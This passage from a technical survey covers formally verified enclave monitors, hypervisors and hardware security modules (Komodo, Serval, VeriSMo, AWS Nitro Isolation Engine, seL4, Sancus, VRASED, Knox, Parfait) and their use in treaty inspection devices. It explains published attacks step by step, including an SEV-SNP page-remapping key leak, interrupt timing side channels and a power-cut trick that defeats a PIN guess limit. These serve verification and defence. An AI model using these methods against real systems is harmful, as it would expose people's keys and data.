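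4. **Start.** The operating system calls Enter. The enclave runs until it calls Exit, makes an error or meets an interrupt. After an interrupt, the monitor saves the enclave's registers in a protected page, and the operating system can continue the program only through Resume.
5. **Attest.** The running enclave can ask the monitor for a code computed from its fingerprint, some data of its choice and a secret key that the monitor generated when the machine started.
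6. **Stop.** After calling Stop, the operating system can take the pages back one by one with Remove.

The operating system builds the enclave, but nobody has to trust it to do so correctly. If it alters one instruction or starts the program in the wrong place, the fingerprint differs and the attestation reveals the change.

Checking the attestation code requires the secret key that produced it, so only the monitor on that machine can check it. Ferraiuolo and colleagues left remote attestation to an additional trusted enclave, which they had not yet written. An inspector would need that enclave to check a host's device from a separate computer.

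### Layers of proof

Ferraiuolo and colleagues wrote the specifications in Dafny, a language whose verifier passes each proof obligation to the Z3 solver. The proof has four layers.

The lowest layer is a model of the ARM processor that covers 25 instructions and only the features the monitor uses. The monitor cannot pass verification if it uses anything else. The model also covers enclaves, whose code is unverified, so it assumes that a running enclave may put any values in its own registers and in any page it is allowed to write.

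The monitor is written in assembly language, so the proof doesn't rely on a compiler being correct. Each short procedure has a specification of what must be true before it runs and what will be true afterwards. For example, one procedure uses two instructions to copy a special register into memory. The address must be valid beforehand. Afterwards, the chosen word of memory must equal the register, and no other word may have changed. The solver checks that the two instructions meet this specification.

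An abstract specification describes the table of page owners and types, but not how the monitor stores it. For most calls, the specification is a function that takes the current table and the caller's arguments and returns a new table and a success or error code. The proof shows that the assembly code always produces the same result as the function.

The top layer is noninterference, which Ferraiuolo and colleagues proved one call at a time. Two states that look the same to an observer L must still look the same to L after the same call. For confidentiality, L is an operating system colluding with a malicious enclave. L can see the ordinary registers, all unprotected memory and that enclave's pages, as well as which other pages are in use and for what, but not the data in them. For integrity, L is the enclave that needs protection.

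An enclave must release some information to be useful, so the theorem has four exceptions, each limited to a particular moment. The operating system may learn why an enclave stopped, what value it returned, and which pages it took or gave back while running. For example, the proof may treat register R0 as public just after an enclave requests a service, because R0 then holds the service's number, but not after an interrupt, when R0 could contain part of a secret key.

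Like HyperFlow's rules, these exceptions don't limit how much an enclave's own program reveals, in this case through its return value, so the inspection program would need its own proof.

### Cost and speed

Komodo has 2,710 lines of implementation, 4,446 lines of trusted specification and 18,655 lines of proof annotations. The trusted lines include the ARM model and a 650-line program that prints the final assembly code. Checking what the proof relies on therefore takes more reading than checking the implementation directly.

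Reading the code is a poor substitute for verifying it. Before Komodo, its developers had written a similar monitor, without a proof, in about 950 lines of C and assembly. They discovered critical security bugs in it only while specifying and verifying Komodo. For example, the call that created an enclave took two page numbers and checked that both pages were free, but nobody had considered what would happen if the two numbers were the same.

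The verified monitor had bugs too, all in parts that the proof assumed to be correct or did not fully specify. The printing program mixed up two sets of registers, and the code lacked some instructions that force the processor to finish one operation before starting another. The developers found these bugs by running the monitor.

Komodo took about two person-years to build, not counting some hashing code that it reused. Around six person-months of that went into adding dynamic memory, which Intel had specified in 2014 for the second version of SGX. Updating the noninterference proof took only three person-weeks. This is good evidence that verified software can change faster than hardware, although the developers were extending a system they already knew well.

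Entering an enclave and returning took 738 cycles on Komodo, compared with about 7,100 on SGX. Komodo's processor ran at 900 MHz and the SGX processor at 2 GHz, so the times were roughly 0.8 and 3.6 microseconds. SGX also encrypts memory, which Komodo's test machine did not. In a more realistic test, a notary program that stamps documents with a counter and signs them ran as fast in a Komodo enclave as in an ordinary Linux process.

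The prototype ran on a Raspberry Pi 2, which can't isolate the secure world's memory or support hardware attestation, so it was insecure in practice. Ferraiuolo and colleagues say that moving it to a suitable ARM machine would not change the proof, because the missing features matter only when the machine starts.

### One core and no clock

Komodo's monitor and enclaves can use only one core, although the operating system may run on others. This avoids having two cores change the page table at the same time. The simplest way to support more cores would be a lock that lets only one core run the monitor at a time, but the developers left it for future work.

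The ARM model also has no clock and no caches, so the proof doesn't cover cache timing leaks. Ferraiuolo and colleagues suggest that a later version could switch on hardware cache partitioning. Komodo does prevent attacks that rely on observing page faults, because the operating system can't remove a page from a running enclave.

### What the theorem lets through

In *Noninterference specifications for secure systems*, Nelson, Bornholt and colleagues compared the theorems of eleven verified systems and found that several used "noninterference" for different properties. Komodo's integrity theorem is weaker than its name suggests.

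Suppose the monitor had a call that let the operating system overwrite an enclave's memory with zeros. If the operating system made this call in two states that looked the same to the enclave, the enclave's memory would then contain the same zeros in both. The states would still look the same, so the theorem would hold even though the call had destroyed the enclave's data. On an inspection device, a call like this could reset the detector's count during a measurement.

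The theorem misses this because it compares two runs in which the operating system makes the same calls. Goguen and Meseguer's original definition compares runs with and without an outsider's actions, so it would reject the zeroing call. According to Nelson and colleagues, Komodo's property is closer to nonleakage, which protects the data in a system but doesn't stop one party from noticing or being affected by another's actions. The gap would close if the theorem also required each action by an outsider to leave everything the enclave can see unchanged.

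Komodo's monitor can't zero a running enclave's memory, because its code matches a detailed specification that includes no such call. The noninterference theorem alone doesn't rule out such a call, so an inspector would also have to read the specification.

### Komodo again, in four weeks

Two years after Komodo, Nelson, Bornholt and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling symbolic evaluation for automated verification of systems code with Serval*, verified a version of it for RISC-V in about four person-weeks. Their tool, Serval, starts from an interpreter, an ordinary program that carries out a processor's instructions one at a time. Serval runs the interpreter on symbols instead of numbers. For a short program that computes the sign of x, the result is a formula:

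    −1 if x < 0,   1 if x > 0,   0 otherwise

A solver then checks that the formula agrees with the specification for every x. The code can't contain unbounded loops, or the interpreter would never finish, but a monitor's calls rarely need them. Serval works on the finished machine code, so developers can write in C and use a standard compiler without trusting it.

The comparison with Komodo's two person-years overstates Serval's advantage, because the team could reuse Komodo's design and much of its earlier C code, and left out attestation and dynamic memory. Still, the solver needed only about five minutes to check the code and another eight for the security properties. The new version's noninterference theorem also rules out the zeroing call, though Nelson and colleagues caution that the original theorem may exclude some bugs that the new one allows.

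Both proofs assume a correct processor, but the U54, the commercial RISC-V core used in this project, had bugs. It ignored the setting that controls access to its performance counters, so any program could read them. This created a covert channel between programs that should have been isolated. The team changed the monitor to save and restore all the counters whenever it switches programs. The core also applied its memory protection too strictly to large pages, so the monitor avoids them.

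They then tried Serval on Keystone, an open-source monitor for RISC-V enclaves that had no formal specification. Writing one led them to suggest two design changes. Keystone let an enclave create further enclaves inside itself, which violated the rule that one enclave must not influence another's state. It also carried out a complicated page-table check that its hardware protection made unnecessary. Running the verifier on the code revealed two bugs, including a buffer overflow, where a program can write past the end of a block of memory. Keystone's developers fixed both bugs and adopted both design changes.

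### The page that VeriSMo had to clear

AMD's SEV-SNP protects a whole virtual machine from the hypervisor, the program that divides a server into virtual machines. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory and tracks the owner of each page. A small security module runs inside the virtual machine with more privileges than its operating system and handles tasks such as attestation and key storage.

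*VeriSMo* (Zhou, Anjali and colleagues, 2024) presents the first verified module of this kind. The module runs on several cores, and the hypervisor can interrupt it at any moment and change the state of the hardware. To handle this, the researchers first proved, for an abstract machine, that no action by the hypervisor can expose or alter the private memory as long as the module meets certain conditions before each sensitive instruction. They then proved that the module's Rust code always meets those conditions. A 32-core machine checks the proofs in about six minutes.

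One of these conditions exposed an attack that AMD's own module had overlooked. Suppose a physical page holds the module's secret key:

1. The guest operating system asks the module to share the page at address A with the hypervisor. The module agrees and marks A as no longer private.
2. The hypervisor controls which physical page each address refers to. It points A at the page that contains the key.
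3. The guest operating system asks for A to become private again. The module approves the page and gives the guest access.

The guest can now read the key. The module confirmed that A belonged to the guest but didn't check that A still referred to the same physical page. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because the module and the guest share an encryption key. The processor detects the problem only later, when the module tries to use its own page and that page is missing.

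The fix is to clear the page after approving it and before handing it over. Zhou and colleagues reported the bug to AMD in May 2023, and AMD fixed it. Early versions of COCONUT, a later module that reused much of AMD's code, still had the bug. An ordinary test would probably not have caught it, since it occurs only when the guest and the hypervisor cooperate in a particular order. VeriSMo's proof excludes physical attacks and assumes that the Rust compiler and an existing cryptographic library are correct.

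### What the Nitro Isolation Engine controls

Amazon Web Services (AWS) has brought this approach to a large commercial system. It announced the Nitro Isolation Engine in December 2025 and released it in June 2026 on all servers that use its Graviton5 processor. InfoQ (2026) reported that these were the first servers in a major public cloud with formally verified isolation between virtual machines.

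A hypervisor does many jobs besides isolation, and in an ordinary design a bug in any of them could expose a customer's data. AWS moved isolation into a separate component beneath the rest of its hypervisor. Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* describes it as the only part of the system that controls access to a virtual machine's memory, registers and devices. The rest of the hypervisor must go through a small set of calls, much as the operating system does in Komodo.

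According to Mulligan's *Nitro Isolation Engine* (2025), the most important thing the engine controls is a set of address tables. Each virtual machine has its own tables, which translate a program's addresses into what appear to be physical addresses. A second stage of tables then translates these into real locations in the server's memory. If a page of real memory appears only in one virtual machine's second-stage tables, no other virtual machine can read it. The rest of the hypervisor can't edit these tables directly.

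### What AWS proved

Saidi lists four kinds of property:

- **Confidentiality and integrity.** Nobody without permission can read or change a virtual machine's private data.
- **Functional correctness.** Each verified call does what its specification requires.
- **No runtime errors.** The code never reaches a state in which it would crash.
- **Memory safety.** The code never reads or writes outside the memory it is supposed to use.

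The confidentiality theorem is a form of noninterference with stated exceptions for information that a virtual machine may release. Integrity takes a different form than in Komodo, requiring that an operation on one virtual machine leave the private state of every other unchanged. An operation on machine B that zeroed part of machine A's memory would violate this requirement.

The engine is written in Rust, whose compiler prevents many memory errors. AWS defined μRust, a subset of Rust that is large enough for the engine and simple enough to give an exact mathematical meaning, in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. Each function's specification describes the memory the function may use, so the proof doesn't need to cover the rest. The proof works backwards through the function from the required result to the conditions that must hold at the start. AWS used other tools for the locks that coordinate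 the processor's cores.

Mulligan put the models and proofs at about 260,000 lines in December 2025. By mid-2026, Chong, Dockins and colleagues reported about 330,000, roughly fourteen times the combined length of Komodo's specification and proof. A proof of this size was possible partly because AWS designed the engine for verification from the beginning.

According to Chong and colleagues, the engine's proof covers the main calls for managing virtual machines, power management, some utility calls and part of the handling of memory faults. It does not yet cover the management of attached devices or of the virtual interrupt controller. The omission of devices is significant because many can read and write memory without going through the processor, so a mistake in managing them could break isolation even if every verified call were correct.

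Saidi calls Nitro the first formally verified cloud hypervisor, but this needs qualifying. AWS has verified only part of one component, though it designed that component so that isolation depends on it alone. University researchers had also proved a hypervisor secure before. Columbia Engineering (2021) made a similar claim for SeKVM, a verified version of a widely used hypervisor, and Mulligan names SeKVM as an inspiration. Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* makes a narrower claim that is easier to defend, that Nitro is the first formally verified hypervisor in a commercial cloud.

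### What AWS assumes and what outsiders can check

The proof assumes that the Rust compiler and the hardware are correct. For Graviton5, the hardware assumption covers a large commercial processor, whose address translation must match the model exactly. Hardware faults occur even in much simpler chips, such as the U54, which has faulty counters.

The properties AWS lists do not include timing, which the company handles through a design rule. In *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels*, AWS promises that customers never share a core's threads or its first- and second-level caches. This rule resembles the partitioning in MTIsolation and removes many of the best-known leaks. But nobody has published a proof that it is sufficient, like the one Lau and colleagues published for their small processor, and customers on the same server may still compete for other hardware, such as the path to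 main memory.

Outsiders can examine some of the work. AWS has open-sourced AutoCorrode, the library it built for reasoning about Rust in Isabelle/HOL. According to PLDI's *Deep dive into the AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, participants at the 2026 programming languages conference could work through example proofs from the project. Wilson (2026), in *Overview of the AWS Nitro System*, also points to a technical paper open for public review.

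None of this lets an outsider rerun the complete proof. When the engine became generally available, Saidi wrote only that AWS planned to let third parties inspect the source code and proofs. That may be enough for a cloud customer, which already trusts AWS with its data and has a contract. But a rival state would have only AWS's word that the proof exists and matches the code until its own inspector could rerun the proof.

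Even with the full proof, the inspector would need evidence that a particular server runs the verified code. Wilson describes a security chip that protects each server against unauthorized changes to its built-in software. AWS also designs that chip, so the evidence would come from the company under inspection.

### seL4 and the limits of timing

These projects are usually compared with seL4, a microkernel, which is a small operating system core that keeps programs apart and lets them communicate. It has about 10,000 lines of C and assembly code. The original proof that the C code meets its specification took 11 person-years and about 20 lines of proof per line of code. Komodo needed about seven lines of proof per line of code, partly because it used an automatic solver and partly because a monitor does less than a microkernel. Komodo has no scheduler, manages no devices and doesn't pass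 messages between enclaves, while seL4 has to support general communication between programs.

seL4's confidentiality theorem, like Komodo's, is a form of nonleakage. The seL4 project has announced that the company Proofcraft extended the theorem to 64-bit Arm, the architecture Graviton5 uses. Earlier proofs covered functional correctness and integrity, so this extension completes seL4's main security proofs for that architecture. Unlike AWS's engine, seL4 is open source, so a host and an inspector could both rerun the proofs today.

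The theorem covers one coarse form of timing. It requires a fixed schedule in which each group of programs runs at a preset point and no program can influence the scheduler, so a program can't send a message by finishing early or asking for more time.

The theorem doesn't cover finer timing, such as delays that depend on what the previous program left in the cache. The kernel's specification doesn't include caches, so it treats states that differ only in cache contents as the same. Kernel developers can clear the caches between turns, but whether this removes every trace depends on the processor. A host and an inspector who want to run their programs on the same chip would therefore need a theorem about the hardware, like the one for MTIsolation, as well as the one about the monitor.

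## Proved designs that were later broken: Sancus and VRASED

A theorem about hardware helps only if it matches the hardware as built. Sancus and VRASED are security designs for microcontrollers, the small, cheap processors inside meters, sensors and car parts. Both came with proofs, but in 2022 researchers published working attacks on them. Both designs extend openMSP430, an open-source version of a 16-bit Texas Instruments chip. openMSP430 has no cache or branch predictor, so it avoids many of the leaks found in larger processors, and an inspection device could well use something like it.

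### Sancus: interrupts that should reveal nothing new

Sancus builds enclaves into the processor. Only an enclave's own code can read or write its data, and other software can enter that code only at its first instruction. An interrupt is a signal, for example from a timer, that makes the processor pause its program and run other code, called the handler. The original Sancus processor ignored interrupts while an enclave was running, so an enclave stuck in a loop could freeze the whole device.

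In *Provably Secure Isolation for Interruptible Enclaved Execution on Small Microprocessors* (2020), Busi, Noorman and colleagues added interrupts. They assumed the attacker controls all software outside the enclave and has a timer accurate to one cycle. In one of their examples, an enclave checks a password. If the password is right, the enclave runs a 4-cycle store. If it is wrong, the enclave runs two 1-cycle instructions that do nothing, then a 2-cycle jump. Both paths take 4 cycles, so the attacker can't tell from the total running time whether the password was right.

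Interrupts spoil this, because the processor finishes its current instruction before starting the handler. If an interrupt arrives just after the branch, the handler starts after 4 cycles when the password is right and after 1 cycle when it is wrong. Making this delay constant isn't enough, because the attacker can then time the rest of the enclave's run. The design therefore adds padding both before and after the handler. Leaving out fixed overheads, the cycles add up like this:

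| | Right password | Wrong password |
|---|---|---|
| Time to finish the interrupted instruction | 4 | 1 |
| Padding before the handler | 2 | 5 |
| **Delay the attacker sees** | **6** | **6** |
| Padding after the handler | 4 | 1 |
| Remaining instructions | 1 | 4 |
| **Time from resuming to finishing** | **5** | **5** |

The first padding extends every delay to 6 cycles, the longest time any instruction was supposed to take. The second padding equals the time the interrupted instruction took. Further rules cover interrupts that arrive during the padding, since an attacker could otherwise count the enclave's instructions by interrupting it repeatedly.

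The security claim is a form of full abstraction:

    for all enclaves A and B:
    no attacker without interrupts can tell A from B
    if and only if
    no attacker with interrupts can tell A from B

The theorem guarantees only that an enclave that is safe without interrupts stays safe with them. It does not rule out leaks that exist without interrupts. For example, without the two do-nothing instructions, the password check takes 18 cycles for a right password and 16 for a wrong one, which leaks the answer with or without interrupts.

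Working on the proof exposed several less obvious problems. Suppose one enclave always returns 0, while another reads the same unprotected memory address twice and returns the difference. Without interrupts, both return 0. With interrupts, an attacker can change the memory between the two reads and tell the enclaves apart. Busi and colleagues therefore banned enclaves from accessing unprotected memory. They also banned enclaves from changing the interrupt settings, and interrupt handlers from re-entering the interrupted enclave.

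### VRASED: state machines around a key

VRASED lets a remote verifier check which software a microcontroller holds. The verifier sends a random challenge, and the device returns an authentication code computed from the challenge, the contents of its memory and a secret key. Malware may control all the ordinary software on the device, so hardware has to protect the key.

De Oliveira Nunes, Eldefrawy and colleagues (2018), in *Formally Verified Hardware/Software Co-Design for Remote Attestation*, put the key and the attestation program in read-only memory. They then added a small circuit that watches seven signals from the processor, including the address of the current instruction and the address of any data it reads or writes. The circuit's only output resets the chip. One part of it enforces this rule:

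    if    the current instruction is outside the attestation program
    and   the processor is reading from the key's addresses
    then  reset the chip

This part is a state machine with two states, "run" and "reset". Another state machine, with five states, makes sure the processor enters the attestation program only at its first instruction and leaves only after its last. Otherwise, malware could jump into the middle and misuse a fragment that handles the key. An interrupt during attestation also causes a reset. Other state machines reserve a region of memory for the program's working data and block direct memory access (DMA), which lets devices read and write memory without going through the processor.

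The designers expressed each rule in temporal logic, a notation for statements such as "whenever this happens, the chip resets". A tool translated the circuit's Verilog into the input language of the model checker NuSMV, which checked all the rules together in 0.28 seconds. The circuit is easy to check because it has few states. The complete design uses 193 more logic cells than the original chip (6.3% more) and takes 0.45 seconds to attest 4 kilobytes of memory at 8 MHz.

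The device computes the code it returns with a function from HACL*, the verified cryptographic library. The function has been proved to compute the right result, stay within its own memory and not branch on secrets. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues used a theorem prover to combine these guarantees with the hardware rules. The combined theorems show that the code reflects the memory as it was when attestation began, and that malware can't forge it without breaking the underlying cryptography.

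Some of the connections between these parts were informal. HACL*'s guarantee was in a different logical language, so the designers restated it by hand. They also made five assumptions about the processor and two about the compiler, and excluded physical attacks. One assumption was that when a function returns, it leaves every register it used clean. Compilers usually guarantee less, since under common conventions a function restores some registers and may leave working values in others.

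The designers had found a flaw in SMART, an earlier attestation design. SMART assumed that a command to disable interrupts takes effect at once, but there was a short delay during which an attacker could compromise the key.

### What *Mind the Gap* found

*Mind the Gap* (Bognar, Van Bulck and Piessens, 2022) examined Sancus and VRASED and tested its attacks on cycle-accurate simulations of the published circuits. Every attack violated a property that the designers had proved. *Beyond the Surface* (Van Bulck, 2024) reports a total of more than 16 mismatches and omissions. *Mind the Gap* traced them to three causes: the circuit differed from the model, the model left out something an attacker can do, or the reasoning contained an error.

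**The circuit differed from the model.** Busi, Focardi and Luccio (2024), in *Bridging the Gap*, list seven such cases for Sancus:

| Assumption in the model | Behavior of the circuit |
|---|---|
| No instruction takes more than 6 cycles | One took 7 |
| Each instruction has a fixed duration | The first one after an interrupt took an extra cycle |
| An interrupted enclave can resume only once | It could resume repeatedly |
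| A handler can't restart the enclave it interrupted | It could |
| There is only one enclave | Software could create several |
| Enclaves can't access unprotected memory | They could |
| Enclaves can't change how interrupts work | They could |

The first two break the padding. If an interrupt arrives at the start of a 7-cycle instruction, the instruction runs one cycle past the intended 6-cycle delay, and the first padding cannot be negative to make up for it.

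The missing bans are more surprising, because the designers had introduced them to make the proof work. For example, they knew it was dangerous to let enclaves access unprotected memory and had written a rule against it, but the circuit did not enforce the rule. A test program that tried to break each rule would have revealed this.

In the Sancus model, an outside device can exchange data with the processor and request interrupts, but it has no direct memory access (DMA). Checking within the model therefore could not have exposed one of the attacks that Bognar and colleagues report, a new side channel based on DMA. A device with DMA shares the memory with the processor, so delays in the device's own requests can reveal when the processor is using the memory.

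Some failures came from errors in the reasoning, which Bognar and colleagues call "deductive errors". These probably concern VRASED, because according to *Exceptions Prove the Rule*, by Busi, Degano and colleagues, nobody had found a fault in the logic of the Sancus proof before September 2024. VRASED's argument combined results from several tools and one manual translation, which created many opportunities for a mistake.

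### Repairs and replies

Bognar and colleagues published patches for the circuit flaws where they could. They describe the patches as ad hoc fixes that leave the underlying causes in place and can't rule out further vulnerabilities.

Some of Sancus's designers also attacked it. Van Bulck and Piessens had co-written the 2020 proof, and members of the original team later published the next two studies of its flaws.

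VRASED's flaws may also affect designs that build on it, because a design that reuses a proof inherits any gap between the proof and the circuit. At least three designs, RATA, APEX and PURE, build on VRASED's code and security argument. In *Mind the Gap* (May 2022), Bognar and colleagues demonstrated one attack on APEX and warned that their attacks on VRASED might also work on the designs derived from it. *CASU* (September 2022) presented a secure update system that uses VRASED to check new software, and stated that this check "inherits the security properties of VRASED".

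### Learning a model from the circuit

Busi, Focardi and Luccio tried to avoid mismatches by deriving the model from the circuit. Their tool, ALVIE, generates small programs for an attacker and an enclave and runs them on a simulator built from Sancus's Verilog. It uses the responses to build a state machine that predicts what the attacker will see. It does this for two values of the secret, with and without interrupts. If the attacker can tell the two values apart only with interrupts, ALVIE returns a program that demonstrates the leak.

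The tool found six of the seven mismatches in the original circuit. It could not test for the seventh because it doesn't yet support multiple enclaves. It also found that the patches for those six worked and that later changes had not undone them.

ALVIE's guarantee is statistical. It checks a candidate model by comparing the model's predictions with the simulator on randomly chosen sequences of actions, starting with 530 sequences at the settings used for Sancus. If it finds no leak, there is at least a 96% chance that its learned models are accurate enough to keep the probability of a wrong verdict below about 4%. But attackers don't choose their actions at random, so a rare sequence could still leak. The search also covers only the kinds of instructions and attacks the user specifies.

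ALVIE found two new mismatches between the patched version of Sancus and its model. An enclave could reset the chip, either with an explicit command or by trying to access forbidden memory, but in the model these actions raise an exception that hands control to a separate piece of the attacker's code. An attacker could schedule an interrupt and tell which branch the enclave had taken by whether the interrupt's handler ran before the reset.

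### A false theorem

*Exceptions Prove the Rule* shows that the obvious repair, making the circuit raise an exception as in the model, would still leave a leak because the model itself was wrong.

The counterexample is an enclave that branches on a secret. One branch runs two 1-cycle instructions and then attempts a forbidden 4-cycle write. The other immediately attempts a forbidden 6-cycle write. Both raise an exception 6 cycles after the branch, so an attacker without interrupts can't tell them apart. If an interrupt arrives just after the branch, the first path finishes its current 1-cycle instruction and then the interrupt handler runs. On the second path, the exception arrives at the end of the write and cancels the waiting interrupt. The attacker can therefore tell which path the enclave took by whether the interrupt handler runs.

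The 2020 theorem was therefore false as stated, even for the model. Its proof was done on paper and relied on about 35 pages of definitions, by Van Bulck's count. A proof assistant would have rejected the proof, but it would not have caught the model's mistaken 6-cycle limit.

The proposed repair starts the exception code a fixed 6 cycles after the forbidden instruction begins. In the counterexample, the exception code then starts 8 cycles after the branch on the first path and 6 cycles after it on the second. An attacker can now tell the paths apart even without interrupts, so the theorem no longer guarantees that interrupts are harmless for this enclave. The repair makes the theorem true, but the secret still leaks, and the programmer is now responsible for preventing that.

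In most of the Sancus findings from 2022, the theorems held for a model that differed from the device. This is the usual explanation for these cases, but it understates the weaknesses of the proofs. Verifying the circuit description itself, as Granite's designers did, removes the risk of a separate model with the wrong instruction timings, but people still have to decide what the attacker can do and see.

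### Questions to put to a proved design

A host or an inspector who receives a proved design could start with these questions:

- **How much of the circuit did the checker examine?** VRASED's added hardware accounts for only 193 of the finished chip's 3,237 logic cells. The designers assumed that the rest of the processor worked as specified.
- **Where do the numbers in the model come from?** Sancus's 6-cycle limit came from the documentation for the Texas Instruments chip. Van Bulck describes a tool, MicroProfiler, that generates every instruction and builds a leakage model from how the processor behaves. Each side could run such a test on its own copy of the device.
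- **Does the model include every connection to the chip?** An engineer should be able to match each port, timer and memory channel to something in the attacker's list of abilities.
- **Is the guarantee absolute or relative?** A proof that a new detector interface adds no leaks wouldn't tell the host whether the device already had some.
- **Can outsiders attack the real design?** Bognar and colleagues thanked both teams for making their systems open source. They could not have run these simulations if the designers had published only their theorems.
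- **Who repeats the checks after a change?** ALVIE takes between an hour and a couple of days on a server, so both sides could run it before accepting an update.

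## A small device proved from specification to wires: Knox and Parfait

VRASED's designers verified a small added circuit and assumed that the processor around it worked. When a device has only one job, researchers can check the processor, the software and the outside wires together. A group at MIT has done this for hardware security modules, small devices that hold a secret and answer a few commands.

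Certificate authorities such as Let's Encrypt keep their signing keys in these modules, and Apple, Google and WhatsApp use them to protect the keys to their customers' backups. Athalye (2024), in *Formally Verifying Secure and Leakage-Free Systems*, says billions are in use, including the secure processor in every iPhone and the USB keys people use to log in. Someone who breaks into the computer connected to a module can send commands to the module but can't read its memory.

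Treaty logic has a similar structure. The host's secret is inside the device, the inspector sends commands from outside, and the two have agreed on a short list of replies. A chip that counts an AI cluster's computation and reports only whether the total is below a limit would work the same way. None of these devices needs to run strangers' programs, so most of what MTIsolation and Komodo prove is irrelevant to them. Isolation also wouldn't be enough because, as Athalye points out, a program that sends out its own secret key can still be perfectly isolated from every other program.

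A module that guards a backup key with a four-digit PIN could have this specification, slightly simplified from Athalye's:

    store(new_secret, new_pin):
        save both and set attempts to 0

    retrieve(guess):
        if attempts ≥ 10:  reply Error
        if guess ≠ pin:    add 1 to attempts and reply Error
        otherwise:         set attempts to 0 and reply with the secret

The limit on guesses is part of the specification. An inspection device could limit the inspector's questions in the same way.

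### Reproducing the wires from the replies

Athalye, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2022), in *Verifying Hardware Security Modules with Information-Preserving Refinement*, defined what it means for a device to reveal no more than such a specification. Their attacker can set every input wire and read every output wire on every clock cycle, and doesn't have to follow the device's communication protocol. The definition requires an emulator, a program that receives the same input signals and can send commands to the specification, but can't see the secrets stored there:

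    there exists an emulator E such that,
    for all secrets and all input signals, on every clock cycle,
    wires(device) = wires(E, given only the specification's replies)

An attacker could run E without the device, so the attacker learns nothing from watching the real wires beyond the replies. The idea comes from zero-knowledge proofs in cryptography, where a conversation reveals nothing if an outsider could have made up an equally convincing one.

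The definition also covers correctness. A second program, the driver, describes how an honest user sends each command over the wires and reads the reply. Anyone who follows the driver must get exactly the reply that the specification gives. The emulator's commands also change the specification's state, for example by using up guesses, and the device must end up in a matching state. The device therefore behaves as if it had received some sequence of permitted commands, whatever signals someone sends. This rules out a backdoor that the host could trigger through the wires, such as an odd pattern of signals that makes every later answer green.

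Labeling each wire as public or secret wouldn't work for these devices, because secrets and commands arrive on the same wires. The specification takes the place of declassification by defining what the device may reveal. A designer who wants the device to reveal the number of wrong guesses has to specify a command that returns it, so anyone who reads the specification can see the exception.

### A PIN check that stops early

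Suppose the module's software compares the guess with the stored PIN one digit at a time and stops at the first difference, as the standard C function strcmp does. If each comparison takes 10 cycles, the device behaves like this:

| Stored PIN | Guess | Specified reply | Time until the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1337 | 1234 | Error | 20 cycles |
| 1337 | 0000 | Error | 10 cycles |
| 0420 | 1234 | Error | 10 cycles |
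| 0420 | 0000 | Error | 20 cycles |

In the first and third rows, the emulator receives the same guess, 1234, and the same reply, Error, so it must wait equally long in both. The real device takes 20 cycles in one and 10 in the other. No emulator can match both, so the proof fails. The emulator can't find the PIN by trying other guesses either, because each extra guess would change the specification's counter, which would then no longer match the device's.

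The leak lets an attacker use each wrong guess to rule out one value for the first digit they don't yet know, so finding the PIN takes at most 37 guesses instead of 10,000. Within the ten guesses allowed, the chance of success rises from 0.1% to about 7%.

The remedy is to compare all four digits every time and reply after a fixed delay. The emulator then only has to pass the guess to the specification, wait for the same delay and send the reply.

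### Knox: three devices

Knox, introduced in 2022, is a tool for proving this property. It treats the software as part of the circuit, stored in its read-only memory. It then runs the whole circuit on symbols instead of numbers, much as Serval does with machine code. A solver checks that the circuit and the emulator produce the same outputs. The engineer guides the proof with hints, which Knox checks.

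The emulator usually runs a copy of the circuit filled with dummy data, like the shadow core in Granite's proof. When the copy is about to act on a command, the emulator reads the command from the copy's memory, sends it to the specification and puts the reply into the copy.

Athalye and colleagues verified a PIN-protected backup module, a password hasher and a token that generates six-digit login codes from a secret and the time. All three use PicoRV32, a small RISC-V processor:

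| | PIN backup | Password hasher | Login token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification, main part (lines) | 32 | 5 | 10 |
| Specification, complete | 60 | 150 | 180 |
| Driver | 110 | 90 | 80 |
| Hardware | 2,670 | 3,020 | 2,950 |
| Software | 190 | 240 | 360 |
| Proof | 470 | 650 | 830 |
| Checking time (minutes) | 217 | 78 | 52 |

A reviewer of the login token would have to read all 180 lines of its specification and the driver, which together are less than a tenth the length of the implementation. The specification is often quoted as ten lines, but that count leaves out the definition of the code-generating algorithm.

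The proofs exposed several bugs, including one in the PIN module that ordinary testing would probably have missed. The software already compared PINs in constant time. But after a right guess it took slightly less time to reset the counter than it took to increase it after a wrong one. An attacker could exploit this as follows:

1. Make nine ordinary wrong guesses.
2. Try every possible PIN, cutting the power each time just after a right guess would have reset the counter but before a wrong guess would have increased it.
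3. The wrong guesses leave no trace, and the right one sets the counter to 0. The attacker doesn't yet know which guess was right, but it can now make nine more ordinary guesses.
4. Repeat until an ordinary guess succeeds.

The buggy software gave the correct reply to every command and recovered properly from power cuts, so it would have passed an ordinary correctness proof. It failed Knox's check because it allowed unlimited guesses, contrary to the specification.

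In the password hasher, a small timing difference revealed which of two memory areas held the current data. The areas alternate, so an observer could learn whether the number of passwords processed so far was odd or even. The login token used a division whose duration depended on secret data. Fixing such problems added little delay. The verified token takes 0.83 milliseconds to produce a code, compared with 0.73 for an unverified version.

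Knox could not handle public-key cryptography, which certificate authorities need for signatures. The specification of a signature is a few lines of mathematics, but the software uses heavily optimized arithmetic that runs for millions of cycles. The solver could not prove in one step that the software matched the specification.

### Parfait: five levels

In 2024, Athalye, Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues, in *Modular Verification of Secure and Leakage-Free Systems*, divided this step into four smaller ones. Their framework, Parfait, relies on a theorem, checked in Rocq, that the property carries over from step to step. If the circuit reveals no more than the assembly code, and the assembly code no more than the specification, then the circuit reveals no more than the specification. The levels are:

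| Level | Connection to the next level |
|---|---|
| Specification, with no notion of time | The developer's proof in F\*, a programming language with built-in proofs |
| Program in Low\*, a C-like part of F\* | KaRaMeL, a translator with a partial proof on paper |
| C program | CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof |
| Assembly code | An extended version of Knox |
| Circuit containing the software, cycle by cycle | |

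The first step can reuse existing proofs. For example, the certificate signer's signature code and its correctness proof both come from HACL\*, a verified cryptographic library.

CompCert's proof guarantees that the compiled program computes the right results, but not that it takes the same time for every secret. Compilers can introduce timing leaks into careful code, as Clang did when it added a secret-dependent branch to code for the encryption scheme Kyber. The gap in CompCert's guarantee doesn't undermine Parfait's proof, which first considers time at the last level, where Knox checks the compiled program on the actual circuit. The method therefore needs no leakage contract between the software and the processor. HACL\* assumes that multiplication takes constant time, and checking the circuits showed that the library's functions do run in constant time on both processors used.

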